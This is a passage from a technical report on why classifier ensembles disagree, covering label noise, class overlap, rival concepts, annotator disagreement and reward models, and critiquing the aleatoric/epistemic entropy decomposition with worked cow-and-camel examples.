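If the slope matters in practice, disagreement should depend heavily on how unsure each member is on its own. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested something close to this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). They trained ten ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. They measured the variance of the members' probabilities on ordinary test images and on shifted ones, including photos from other collections and photos with artificial blur or fog.

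The members disagreed more on the shifted images, as other researchers had found. Abe and colleagues then compared only images on which the members were equally unsure on average. They measured a member's uncertainty as one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities, which for two classes is 2*p*(1 − *p*), twice the logistic slope. The extra disagreement then nearly vanished, and the remaining differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

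We would expect this if the logits varied about equally on both kinds of image and the logistic function produced the difference in disagreement, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. It does show that disagreement can rise on new data just because the images are harder for each network. It doesn't rule out that disagreement can reveal rival concepts, because nobody had built one into these datasets. Abe and colleagues advise caution about using ensembles to separate inherent ambiguity, such as a blurry image, from a lack of knowledge.

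### Whether disagreement helps depends on the labels

Perhaps we could recognize useful disagreement by its effect on accuracy. Wood and colleagues prove that for some measures of error, including squared error and cross-entropy,

expected error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity,

provided that the members' predictions are combined in a way that suits the measure. Bias is how far a typical prediction is from the best one, and variance is how much a member changes with its training data. Diversity measures how far the members are from their combined prediction, and anyone can calculate it without labels. Overlap goes into the noise term, so diversity can be zero even where overlap is severe.

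0/1 loss counts wrong answers. Wood and colleagues prove that, under this loss, the difference between the average member's error and the ensemble's error necessarily depends on the labels, no matter how the ensemble combines its members' answers.

Kim and colleagues give the example of an ensemble in which 75 percent of the members always answer "1" and 25 percent always answer "2". The members' answers never change, so whether voting helps depends on the true labels. If every label is 1, the majority vote is never wrong, while the average member is wrong 25 percent of the time. If half the labels are 1 and half are 2, the vote and the average member are both wrong 50 percent of the time. If every label is 2, the vote is always wrong, while the average member is wrong 75 percent of the time.

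In general, if a share *q* of the members votes for the majority class and that class is correct with probability *p*, voting reduces the error by

(1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1).

On a dark photo with *p* = 0.55, voting can reduce the error rate by at most 5 percentage points, even when the vote is almost evenly split. On a clear photo of a camel, where nearly half the members have copied a wrong label, the reduction can approach 50 points. Voting can therefore remove copied errors but almost none of the error from overlap. Using this difference as a test would require correct labels for the target data, which a detector doesn't have.

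Increasing disagreement among ensemble members doesn't make that disagreement more informative. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles with an extra training term that either rewarded or penalized differences between members. They tested four versions of this term on four image datasets, using both small and large networks. Rewarding differences improved 73 percent of the small-network ensembles, but it made 61 percent of the large-network ensembles worse and had no significant effect on another 29 percent.

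To find out why, they checked how an ordinary ensemble did on the test images where the rewarded ensembles disagreed most. The ordinary ensemble classified most of them correctly. Large networks are confident and correct on most images, so the only way to make them differ there is to make at least one of them less confident or wrong. The extra disagreement therefore fell largely on images the ordinary ensemble had classified correctly, rather than on hard ones.

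### Blur and darkness add overlap to the target data

Classes can also overlap in the target data even if they don't in the source data. Suppose all the source photos show animals in daylight and the classifier later has to work at dusk. Fifty different scenes, 30 with cows and 20 with camels, may now produce nearly the same dark picture. A classifier could have been right about all 50 in daylight, but at dusk the best it can do is answer "cow" every time and get 20 wrong.

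Darkening an image cannot lower the best possible error, because anyone with the clear photos could darken them and apply the same rule. Held-out source photos don't reveal the problem, since they were all taken in daylight.

Dark photos are also unfamiliar to members trained on daylight photos, so we can't count on those members to output 0.55 or 0.45. Because grass is usually darker than sand, a member that learned to classify the background by its brightness might assign a 98 percent probability of "cow" to every dark photo, while a member that uses the animal's shape might favor the other class or neither. A detector would then flag a real difference between the members' rules, but asking a person about the photo would be useless because the person can't see the animal either.

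The same mixture of causes appears in a medical study, *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026). Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues combined three programs that outline the hippocampus in brain scans by estimating the probability that each point in the scan belongs to the hippocampus. They used scans of 100 healthy adults, each scanned once lying still and twice while nodding, which blurs the image. Neuroradiologists who didn't know which scans were which rated them good, medium or bad.

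The ensemble's uncertainty rose as scan quality fell, but the rank correlations were modest, at 0.30 to 0.36. Uncertainty was significantly higher for bad scans than for medium ones, but did not differ significantly between medium and good scans. The entropy of the average prediction had the strongest correlation with quality. It measures total uncertainty, so it rises even if all three programs become unsure together. Variance and the epistemic score, which require the programs to differ, also rose as quality fell.

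The programs were trained on different data, and experts use several protocols for where the hippocampus ends, so some of the disagreement on good scans may reflect different definitions. But nodding during a scan doesn't change those definitions or the hippocampus, so the increase in disagreement must have started with the damaged images. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues note that poor image quality makes the correct outline harder to determine, and also makes a scan unlike the training data in ways that may affect each program differently. They conclude that none of their three measures can easily be attributed to one cause or the other.

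## What it means when human annotators disagree

Two experts can outline the hippocampus differently on the same sharp scan without either making a mistake, because experts follow different protocols for where it ends. The same thing happens with simpler labels. Suppose a photo shows one cow close to the camera and six camels behind it. An annotator who thinks the label should name the nearest animal writes "cow", while one who thinks it should name the most numerous animal writes "camel". Each sees the photo clearly and would give the same label again next week.

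Annotators can label the same photo differently for three main reasons. One of them may make a mistake (label noise), the photo may be too dark to make out (class overlap), or they may mean different things by the category, as with the mixed herd. In the last case, the source labels already contain two rival concepts. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, observe that machine-learning research commonly treats all such disagreement as noise. Averaging away the disagreement also removes the evidence of rival concepts that an ambiguity detector is meant to find.

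However, agreement among annotators doesn't prove that the concept is clear. Everyone would label photo A, the cow on sand, "cow", and asking more people about the source photos wouldn't reveal that classifiers can disagree about photo A.

### Blurry photos

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues asked 2,571 online workers to label the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photos. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 labels, or about 51 per photo. The photos are 32 pixels on a side, which suited the researchers because people rarely disagree about sharp photos of distinct classes. They inserted an obvious photo after every 20 and dropped the 14 people who labeled fewer than 75 percent of the obvious ones correctly.

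Such checks catch careless annotators but miss occasional mistakes by careful ones. If 48 people call a photo a ship and three call it an airplane, the counts alone don't show whether the photo is slightly unclear or three people clicked the wrong button.

Labels that disagree are still useful for training. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image network on either the usual single label per photo or the full distribution of human labels. Using the distribution raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 percent on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos and from 49.4 to 51.4 percent on a set chosen to be unfamiliar. It also made the networks much less confident when they were wrong. The unfamiliar set counts zebras as horses and gazelles as deer. Whether a zebra is a horse depends on the definition of "horse", which more votes on blurry photos of horses would not settle.

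### Sentences that keep people divided

People can disagree about a text even when they can all read it easily. In natural language inference, an annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis, then decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found that disagreements about such pairs often persist as more people rate them.

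Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 500 pairs from five datasets and asked 50 people to rate each one on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They reasoned that if a pair has one right answer and people miss it by varying amounts, the ratings should form a single hump, wider for harder pairs. Two groups with different answers should produce two humps. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings, fitted both a single normal distribution and a mixture of several to the rest, and checked which predicted the ten better.

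Most pairs had a single hump, but in 20 percent of pairs the mixture had a second hump with more than a fifth of the weight, and extra humps rarely made the predictions worse. People disagreed on one pair over whether swatting is necessarily forceful. Someone who thinks it is could apply that rule to every sentence about swatting, so this looks like a difference in meaning. In another pair, it was unclear which phrases referred to the same thing, which is closer to class overlap. Two humps make slips an unlikely explanation, but they don't show whether the cause is a difference in meaning or class overlap.

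If unclear input caused the disagreement, more context should reduce it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski built new pairs and showed raters single words, whole sentences or full paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The advantage of fitting extra peaks to the ratings roughly doubled between words and sentences, then leveled off. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the experiment exploratory because longer texts also take more effort to read. But tired or distracted readers should give scattered ratings, not two separate peaks.

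Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 examples to build the ChaosNLI dataset, described in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). About two thirds of the examples came from two standard collections, SNLI and MNLI, where the original five annotators had split three to two on each one. Workers first had to pass a test of easy questions, which about 40 percent failed for the SNLI and MNLI examples. A tenth of the later questions were hidden checks.

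The new majority differed from the old one on 25 percent of the SNLI examples and 32 percent of the MNLI examples. Two of the SNLI examples show how little a three-to-two vote reveals:

- The premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she's listening to music. Three of the original five annotators said this follows, but 93 of the new 100 chose "neutral".
- The premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. Again, three of the original five said this follows, and the new 100 split exactly 50 to 50.

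For samples of 200 examples, Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels per example from different people, and the proportions were very similar to those in the first set. This shows that 100 labels are enough to measure a split reliably, but it doesn't identify the cause of the disagreement. If every annotator had chosen between two labels by tossing a coin, a second group doing the same would also have split about 50 to 50.

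They also tested language models of the time, such as BERT. Accuracy fell from about 90 percent on the examples with the most human agreement to about 50 percent on those with the least. On the examples with the least agreement, accuracy mostly measures how often a model guessed which label got slightly more votes.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate annotators' mistakes from legitimate disagreements. Four annotators labeled 500 of the MNLI examples in ChaosNLI. They could give an example more than one label, but had to justify each label in a sentence. At least a month later, each annotator reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it rejected their own explanation for it.

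The annotators gave 878 distinct labels across the 500 examples. By this test, 129 of those labels (15 percent) were errors. The other 749 averaged 1.5 per example, so much of the disagreement remained. These examples were hard to agree on from the start, and both the error rate and the average number of labels would probably be lower for ordinary data.

The definition of an error is debatable. In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction and later withdrew the explanation, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. That counts as an error, but the annotator may have found someone else's argument more persuasive. Conversely, a mistake counts as a valid label if the annotator repeats it. If the other three annotators decide by majority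 instead, 642 labels count as valid, and the error rate rises to 27 percent.

Rare labels were often valid. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how few annotators had chosen them, only 42 of the top 100 were errors. GPT-4, which also saw the annotators' explanations, found 46. Nearly all the labels it wrongly flagged came from examples with more than one valid label. Ranking labels by how little confidence a network had in them during training found only 24 errors, compared with about 15 for a random ranking.

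Chew and colleagues reanalyzed these judgments to see whether the annotators were all aiming at one right answer. In their view, a consensus label is defensible if disagreement depends mainly on the example, but there may be several coherent interpretations if it depends on who labels and who judges. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous examples, yet annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on them. This suggests that many of the unusual labels were deliberate, but the researchers identified ambiguous examples from the same annotations, so the two measures aren't independent.

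Chew and colleagues conclude that several interpretations fit the task better than one, but their data support this only weakly. The largest source of variation was how readily each judge accepted explanations in general, and a strict judge can have the same idea of "follows" as a lenient one. Separate interpretations would be better supported if particular annotators consistently accepted each other's labels. That effect was about half the size of the differences between examples, and the analysis included people judging their own labels. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that annotators might also agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training, and that four annotators on one task are limited evidence.

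### What a majority vote does to each cause

Most datasets keep only the majority label, which removes most mistakes that annotators make independently. If each annotator mislabels a clear photo 10 percent of the time, the majority of five is wrong only 0.9 percent of the time. But voting makes shared mistakes more common. If 90 percent of annotators mistake a camel lying down for a cow, the majority of five does so 99 percent of the time.

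Guesses and differences in meaning are harder to remove. The table shows how often two ensemble members would disagree on a new photo if each copied the voted label of a different, similar training photo. It assumes a new random group of annotators votes on each training photo.

| Kind of photo | Annotators giving the more common label | Disagreement with one label per photo | With a vote of 5 | With a vote of 101 |
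|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo, occasional slips | 90% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Photo too dark to read | 55% | 50% | 48% | 26% |
| Mixed herd, two meanings | 60% | 48% | 43% | 4% |

With five votes per photo, slips cause almost no disagreement, but dark photos and mixed herds cause nearly as much as before. A detector can't distinguish dark photos from mixed herds, because each photo has a single label and no record of how close the vote was. With 101 votes, mixed herds also cause little disagreement, since the voted label nearly always matches the 60 percent majority. Dark photos need more votes to reach that point only because their majority is smaller.

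A majority vote among a small fixed panel can completely hide a difference in what the annotators mean. Suppose the same five people label every photo, and three of them name the nearest animal while two name the most numerous. Mixed herds make up 4 percent of the source photos. If the dataset keeps all five labels, the nearest-animal rule has an error of 1.6 percent and the most-numerous rule 2.4 percent, so a tolerance of two percentage points above the best classifier's error admits both. After a vote, the errors become 0 and 4 percent, and the same tolerance excludes the most-numerous rule. Every ensemble member can then learn the nearest-animal rule and agree on every new herd, so a detector would find no ambiguity even though two of the five annotators meant something else.

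When the detector flags a mixed herd, the answer depends on which annotator is asked. One annotator's answer shows what that annotator means by the concept, which may not be what the developer or the users mean.

Training on the vote shares, as Peterson and colleagues did, records how annotators split but not why. A photo that 60 percent of people call a cow gets the same target whether they disagree because it is dark or because it shows a mixed herd. Ensemble members can all learn to output 0.6 for it, so they agree even though the annotators don't. Knowing who gave each label, or asking the same person twice, does more to reveal the cause, because people who apply a different rule answer more consistently than people who are guessing.

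### Preference labels for language models

Developers also use annotators' votes to train chatbots. They show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. When annotators disagree, developers usually take the majority's choice.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) studied each annotator's labels in two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response in 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. Annotators preferred different responses on 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

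The researchers listed ten causes after examining 100 of these pairs per dataset. Three of them then classified 50 more pairs per dataset to check that they applied the list consistently, and their agreement was moderate. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| What divided the annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
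| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, technical level and unclear requests influence more than 75 percent of the disagreements. In this report's terms, people who want short answers and people who want thorough ones have different concepts of "better".

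The classification probably underestimates slips, though, because it has no category for an annotator who clicked the wrong button (the "errors" row refers to mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss or don't mind). Someone looking for a reason to prefer the shorter of two responses will usually find one, even if the annotator chose it by mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues avoided this problem by having annotators write down their own reasons while labeling.

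The usual reward model gives each response a single number. The logistic function then turns the difference between the numbers for responses A and B into the probability that a person prefers A.

When the two numbers are equal, the probability is one half. That could mean nobody cares which response they get, or that half the people strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, and the model can't represent the difference.

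Reward models usually scored one response clearly higher than the other even when annotators disagreed. For one model trained to predict the combined HelpSteer2 scores, the average gap between the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner. The gap was 1.34 points when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

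Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a small gap could identify the strongly divisive pairs. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the single-number models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training them on every individual label instead of the majority's choice made little difference, so keeping all the labels isn't enough if the model has no way to represent a split. The researchers' own models, which predict a range of rewards for each response, scored between 0.58 and 0.65, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on for a single pair. They predicted which response people prefer about as accurately as the single-number models did.

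The language models that developers use to judge chatbots showed the same tendency. With one popular judging prompt, the judge named a winner on 74 percent of the divisive MultiPref pairs and 73 percent of the pairs on which people agreed. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on such a judge. In six cases, a chatbot asked what the user meant by an unclear request, and the judge ruled against that chatbot in five of them.

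## Splitting uncertainty into label randomness and lack of knowledge

An ensemble's average prediction can hide sharp disagreement among its members. In the cow-and-camel example, the average is 0.50 for all three photos, although the members disagree about the concept on photo A, can't make out the animal on photo B, and have partly memorized a wrong label on photo C. The standard remedy splits the uncertainty in that average into two parts, one for randomness in the labels and one for not knowing which classifier is right.

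### The entropy decomposition

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. For two classes, a prediction that gives "cow" the probability *p* has entropy

*h*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

This entropy is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.693. Its unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base 2.

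Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lay out the usual decomposition before criticizing it. For *M* members with predictions *p*₁ to *p*ₘ and average prediction *p̄*,

*h*(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ *h*(*p*ᵢ) + epistemic score.

The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the average prediction. The first term on the right is the average of the members' entropies. People read it as the aleatoric part because, as *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, once you choose one classifier, you have no doubt left about which to use, so any entropy in its prediction must be about the labels. Since nobody knows which classifier to choose, the formula averages over all of them.

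The epistemic score is the remainder. It measures how much information a label gives, on average, about which member produced it. Suppose someone secretly picks one of the ten members at random and draws a label from its prediction. On photo A, the label "cow" makes it 98 percent likely that the member belongs to the group favoring "cow". On photo B, the same label raises that chance only from 50 to 55 percent.

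| Photo | Total uncertainty | Average member entropy | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a cow on sand | 0.693 | 0.098 | 0.595 |
| B, too dark to make out | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| C, a camel much like the mislabeled one | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |

(Row C is off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

The score removes the false alarm on photo B. The votes split five to five on both photos, but the score for photo B is more than a hundred times lower than for photo A.

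The split helps very little with photo C. Label noise ends up in the aleatoric term only if the members' predicted probabilities reflect it, for example by giving a clear camel a 5 percent chance of carrying the label "cow". Members that have memorized a wrong label are confident, so the formula counts their disagreement as lack of knowledge. This is defensible, since we don't know which members to trust on this photo, but finding out wouldn't tell us whether "cow" means the animal or the background.

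### When noise leaves the score alone

Suppose instead that the members don't memorize, and each one outputs the share of "cow" labels among *n* source labels on photos much like the new one. If the true share is *p*, these outputs have mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive an approximation that turns this variance into an epistemic score. They expand the entropy to second order around the average prediction and get

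epistemic score ≈ ½ Σ Var[*p*ₖ] / μₖ,

where the sum runs over the classes and μₖ is the average probability of class *k*. With two classes, both probabilities have the same variance, so

½ · [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] · [1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*)] = 1/(2*n*).

The score does not depend on how noisy the labels are. Mixed labels increase the variance of the members' reports in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), but the entropy curve bends least where labels are most mixed, and this cancels the extra variance exactly. With 100 labels, the score is about 0.005 both for dark photos that split evenly between the classes and for clear photos with 20 percent of their labels wrong. Photo B fits this case because its members are each 0.05 from the average, the standard deviation expected from 100 evenly mixed labels.

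At *p* = 0.5, two members vote differently half of the time no matter how many labels they were trained on, while the score shrinks toward zero as labels are added.

The approximation fails when *p* is very close to 0 or 1. With 100 labels per member, the exact score is 0.0057 if 1 percent of labels are wrong, but 0.0024 if 0.1 percent are, because most members then have no wrong labels. So the first few errors in a clean dataset raise the score, and further errors barely change it.

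The approximation also fails when the members' predictions are far apart. For photo A, it gives 0.461 instead of 0.595. Toure and Stephens suggest using the skewness of the predictions as a warning that the approximation is unreliable, but an even split has no skewness, so photo A would pass their check.

In practice, noise doesn't affect the score only if the members meet two conditions. First, they must report calibrated probabilities, meaning that photos given a 20 percent chance of "cow" carry that label 20 percent of the time. A network trained on noisy data until it matches every label isn't calibrated.

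The second is that the ensemble members vary as a Bayesian posterior would. A posterior weights each possible classifier by how plausible it is given the data. With 100 labels, the posterior's standard deviation in logits is about 0.20 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.46 at *p* = 0.95. If the members' logits instead varied by 0.20 everywhere, the score would be 0.005 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.001 at *p* = 0.95. Ranking by epistemic score would then again put the inputs where the classes overlap first.

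Ordinary training gives no reason to expect ensemble members to vary by the right amount. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, analyzes linear models with more weights than training examples. In these models, the variance between members is proportional to the square of the scale of their random starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the variance even though the data are the same.

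The opposite failure occurs when training pushes every member toward the same best predictor, as with networks trained on many simulated versions of a problem. In one test, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a problem where the correct epistemic uncertainty was fixed at 0.368 nats. The ensembles' score fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end because all the networks had learned to make the same uncertain prediction.

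### Two terms under one ceiling

Wimmer and colleagues object to the decomposition. The aleatoric and epistemic terms can't be negative, and with two classes their sum can't exceed ln 2, so a large value of one limits how large the other can be. A learner that has seen no data should have maximal total uncertainty and maximal epistemic uncertainty. But then its aleatoric uncertainty has to be zero, even if the classes overlap.

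In practice the formula avoids this contradiction by understating the learner's ignorance. If every probability of "cow" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the formula assigns 0.5 nats to label randomness and only 0.193 nats to lack of knowledge, even though the learner does not know how random the labels are.

The ceiling also matters for rival concepts. A photo of a cow on sand at dusk might be so dim that members using the animal give "cow" a probability of 0.7 and members using the background give it 0.3. They disagree about the concept as completely as on photo A, but the score is 0.082, a sixth of photo C's. This low score is reasonable if the person labeling the photo can't see any better than the classifiers, because the label would then reveal little about which rule is right. It is misleading only if we take it to mean there are no rival concepts.

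Wimmer and colleagues' other main objection is that the score measures conflict rather than ignorance. It reaches its maximum when half the members are certain of one class and half are certain of the other. They argue that this split rules out a random label, so it should count as less uncertain than complete ignorance. I think this is a good objection to using the score as a general measure of ignorance, but it has much less force here because rival concepts produce this kind of conflict. The problem is that memorized labels also produce it.

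*JUCAL* recommends treating every score above that of the know-nothing learner as high, without reading much into the differences. Networks tend to become more confident as inputs get further from the training data, so when ensemble members confidently predict opposite classes, it is usually because the input is far from that data, not because its labels are free of randomness. With a threshold of 0.193 nats, photos A and C score high and photo B scores low.

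Some of Wimmer and colleagues' experimental results are more favorable to the epistemic score than their theory is. They trained ten-member ensembles on digits and CIFAR-10 photos at resolutions as low as 3 by 3 pixels, and on tabular data whose four classes they moved progressively closer together. The aleatoric term rose, while the epistemic score mostly stayed low and flat, even where accuracy collapsed. They had expected the epistemic score to rise somewhat and call its behavior inconsistent, but a flat score is useful to someone who wants it to ignore class overlap.

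However, the way an ensemble is built can change whether uncertainty looks like class overlap or missing knowledge. In another test, networks trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones classified shapes that were nearly square. With separately trained networks, the added uncertainty appeared mainly in the aleatoric term, which would suggest overlap. With a Laplace approximation, which draws ensemble members from a bell curve around the weights of a single trained network, most of it appeared in the epistemic term, which would suggest missing knowledge.

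Another argument against the decomposition is that its two terms tend to rise and fall together. Mucsányi and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.88 between them on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on ImageNet. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that this doesn't prove failure. If noisy inputs are also the ones that models know least about, two accurate estimates have to be correlated. A better test is to change one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed. When they do this, the estimate of the fixed kind still changes somewhat.

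### Too many meanings for two words

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) traces the problem back to the categories themselves. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training labels, the randomness in the test labels, the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions, and the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, all of which can differ. "Epistemic" has a similar range of meanings, including uncertainty about a network's weights, which needn't affect its predictions because many weight settings can compute the same function.

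In their account, the epistemic score only estimates how far the total uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and the estimate can be inaccurate. They show this with simple models that allow exact calculations and are guaranteed to converge to the truth eventually. With few data points, the score was still far from the reduction that followed, because the models couldn't yet predict what new data would look like.

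One proposal starts from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of your best available choice, which is the variance for squared error and the entropy for logarithmic loss. The reducible part is how much that expected loss would fall, on average, if you collected unlimited new data, so you have to specify how the data would be collected. This definition doesn't require an ensemble.

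They still find the score useful. Under the name BALD, it is a popular way to choose which examples to label next, and in their experiments it led to better classifiers than choosing by total entropy. This is surprising, because total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction. They suggest that BALD works because it tracks a more immediate quantity, how much the next label would reveal about the model's parameters.

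That interpretation suits ambiguity detection well, since a label for photo A would reveal a lot about which members are right, and these members differ in their concept. A label for photo C would reveal nearly as much, but the members it would distinguish differ only in whether they trained on one bad photo.

*JUCAL* defends the two categories by arguing that competing definitions mostly agree in their broad behavior, even where their numbers differ. As evidence, it reports that on six text-classification datasets, the epistemic term of its 50-member ensembles was lower with the full training data than with a tenth of it, while the aleatoric term showed no consistent trend. The names fit reasonably well in that setting, but the test doesn't show why the members disagreed.

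### Estimating or adjusting each part separately

An alternative that de Jong and colleagues call Gaussian logits computes each part directly instead of subtracting the other from a total. For each logit, every ensemble member outputs a mean, which is its best guess, and a variance, which represents noise. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. The two parts share no upper limit, so both can be large at once.

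If we use the logits for the three photos as the means, the epistemic variances are 15.1 for photo A, 8.7 for photo C and 0.04 for photo B. The photos rank in the same order as before, and C is again a false alarm.

The method makes this worse when it converts the chosen variance into a number comparable to an entropy. It draws random logits from a Gaussian with that variance, converts them to probabilities, averages these and takes the entropy of the result. The members' logits average zero on all three photos, so the averaged probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.693 whatever the variance was. All three photos, including B, therefore get the highest possible epistemic uncertainty. This may help explain why de Jong and colleagues found much more leakage with Gaussian logits than with the entropy decomposition.

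*JUCAL* keeps the ordinary ensemble and adjusts its predictions after training. The usual adjustment, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a single constant, which makes all predictions more confident or all of them less so. That can't help an ensemble whose members are each too unsure but also too similar to one another. *JUCAL* therefore uses two constants. If *z*ᵢ is a member's logit and *z̄* is the average over members, the new logit is

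[*z̄* + *c*₂(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)] / *c*₁.

Raising *c*₁ makes every member less confident, and raising *c*₂ moves the members further apart. The method tries many pairs and keeps the one that gives the correct labels of a held-out dataset the highest average log probability. This search takes minutes on an ordinary processor. On most of the 12 text datasets in the main experiments (six collections, each in a full and a reduced version), an adjusted ensemble of five members did better than a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50.

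These are good calibration results, but they don't extend to distinguishing photo A from photo C. Both constants apply to the whole ensemble, and where the average logit is zero, only their ratio matters. If *c*₂ is half of *c*₁, the scores become 0.316 for A, 0.212 for C and 0.001 for B. Every other positive ratio also leaves the photos in the same order.

Rival concepts agree on nearly all source photos, so fitting *c*₂ on held-out source data provides almost no information about how far apart the members should be on a photo of a cow on sand. The members' disagreements on source photos come from noise, overlap or scarce data. If most of them come from memorized labels, the best fit will tend to move the members closer together, which also shrinks their real disagreement about the concept on the target photos.

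### Lack of knowledge is broader than concept ambiguity

Even a perfect epistemic score, free of all these problems, wouldn't measure concept ambiguity, because people can lack knowledge about a label for other reasons, most commonly a shortage of data. In the ideal case above, the score of 1/(2*n*) comes entirely from having seen only *n* labels, with no rival concept involved.

In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat high epistemic uncertainty as a sign that the model has too little data near an input, and they recommend withholding any explanation of its prediction there. In an ambiguity detector, the same value would trigger a question to the user about what they meant.

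The size of the score doesn't show which reading is right. Suppose 19 of 20 members classify by the animal and one classifies by the background, with the same confidence as on photo A. A cow on sand then scores 0.150. The learner that considers every probability equally plausible scores 0.193, so complete ignorance scores higher than a real rival concept that few members have learned.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) divides epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty, about how close the trained classifier is to the best one in its family, and model uncertainty, about whether the family is the right one. Concept ambiguity doesn't fit either very well. The animal rule and the background rule can both be in the family and tie for best on the source data, so there is no single best rule.

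Young comes closer with a simple example. All training inputs are of one kind, and their labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit, also set by a coin flip, determines the label of a second kind of input that never occurs in training. The epistemic uncertainty about the second kind stays at ln 2 no matter how many training examples are added, but a single label for an input of that kind removes it. A cow on sand is like the second kind of input if the source data contains none, and the hidden bit is whether the user meant the animal or the background.

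This contradicts the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. Young therefore separates uncertainty that more data of the same kind can reduce, such as that caused by a shortage of data, from uncertainty that only a different source of data can reduce, such as concept ambiguity.

But the second group contains more than concept ambiguity. If every source photo shows an animal from the side, the members may disagree about a drone photo of a cow from directly above. One labeled drone photo might fix this, while more photos from the side might never do so. The user could easily label the drone photo without having to decide what they mean by "cow".

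## Experiments that add label noise and measure the epistemic score

Researchers can test whether label noise raises the epistemic score by taking a dataset with clean labels and replacing a known share of them at random. They retrain the ensemble, measure the average epistemic score on clean test inputs, and repeat this at several noise levels. The training inputs stay the same, so if the ensemble members report calibrated probabilities, the aleatoric term should rise while the epistemic score barely changes. If the members memorize wrong labels, the epistemic score should rise.

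De Jong and colleagues prefer this test to the correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues relied on, because two accurate estimates can also correlate. They also show that it isn't enough to check that each term rises with its own kind of uncertainty, because a method that reported the total uncertainty under both names would pass that check, and its two numbers would correlate perfectly. But they go too far when they call a high correlation "a sign of a well-calibrated model", since they point out in their own appendix that a method that doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty also produces one.

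The experiments change labels instead of blurring the training photos because blurring might make the link between photo and label more complicated as well as more random.

### Ten-member ensembles with shuffled labels

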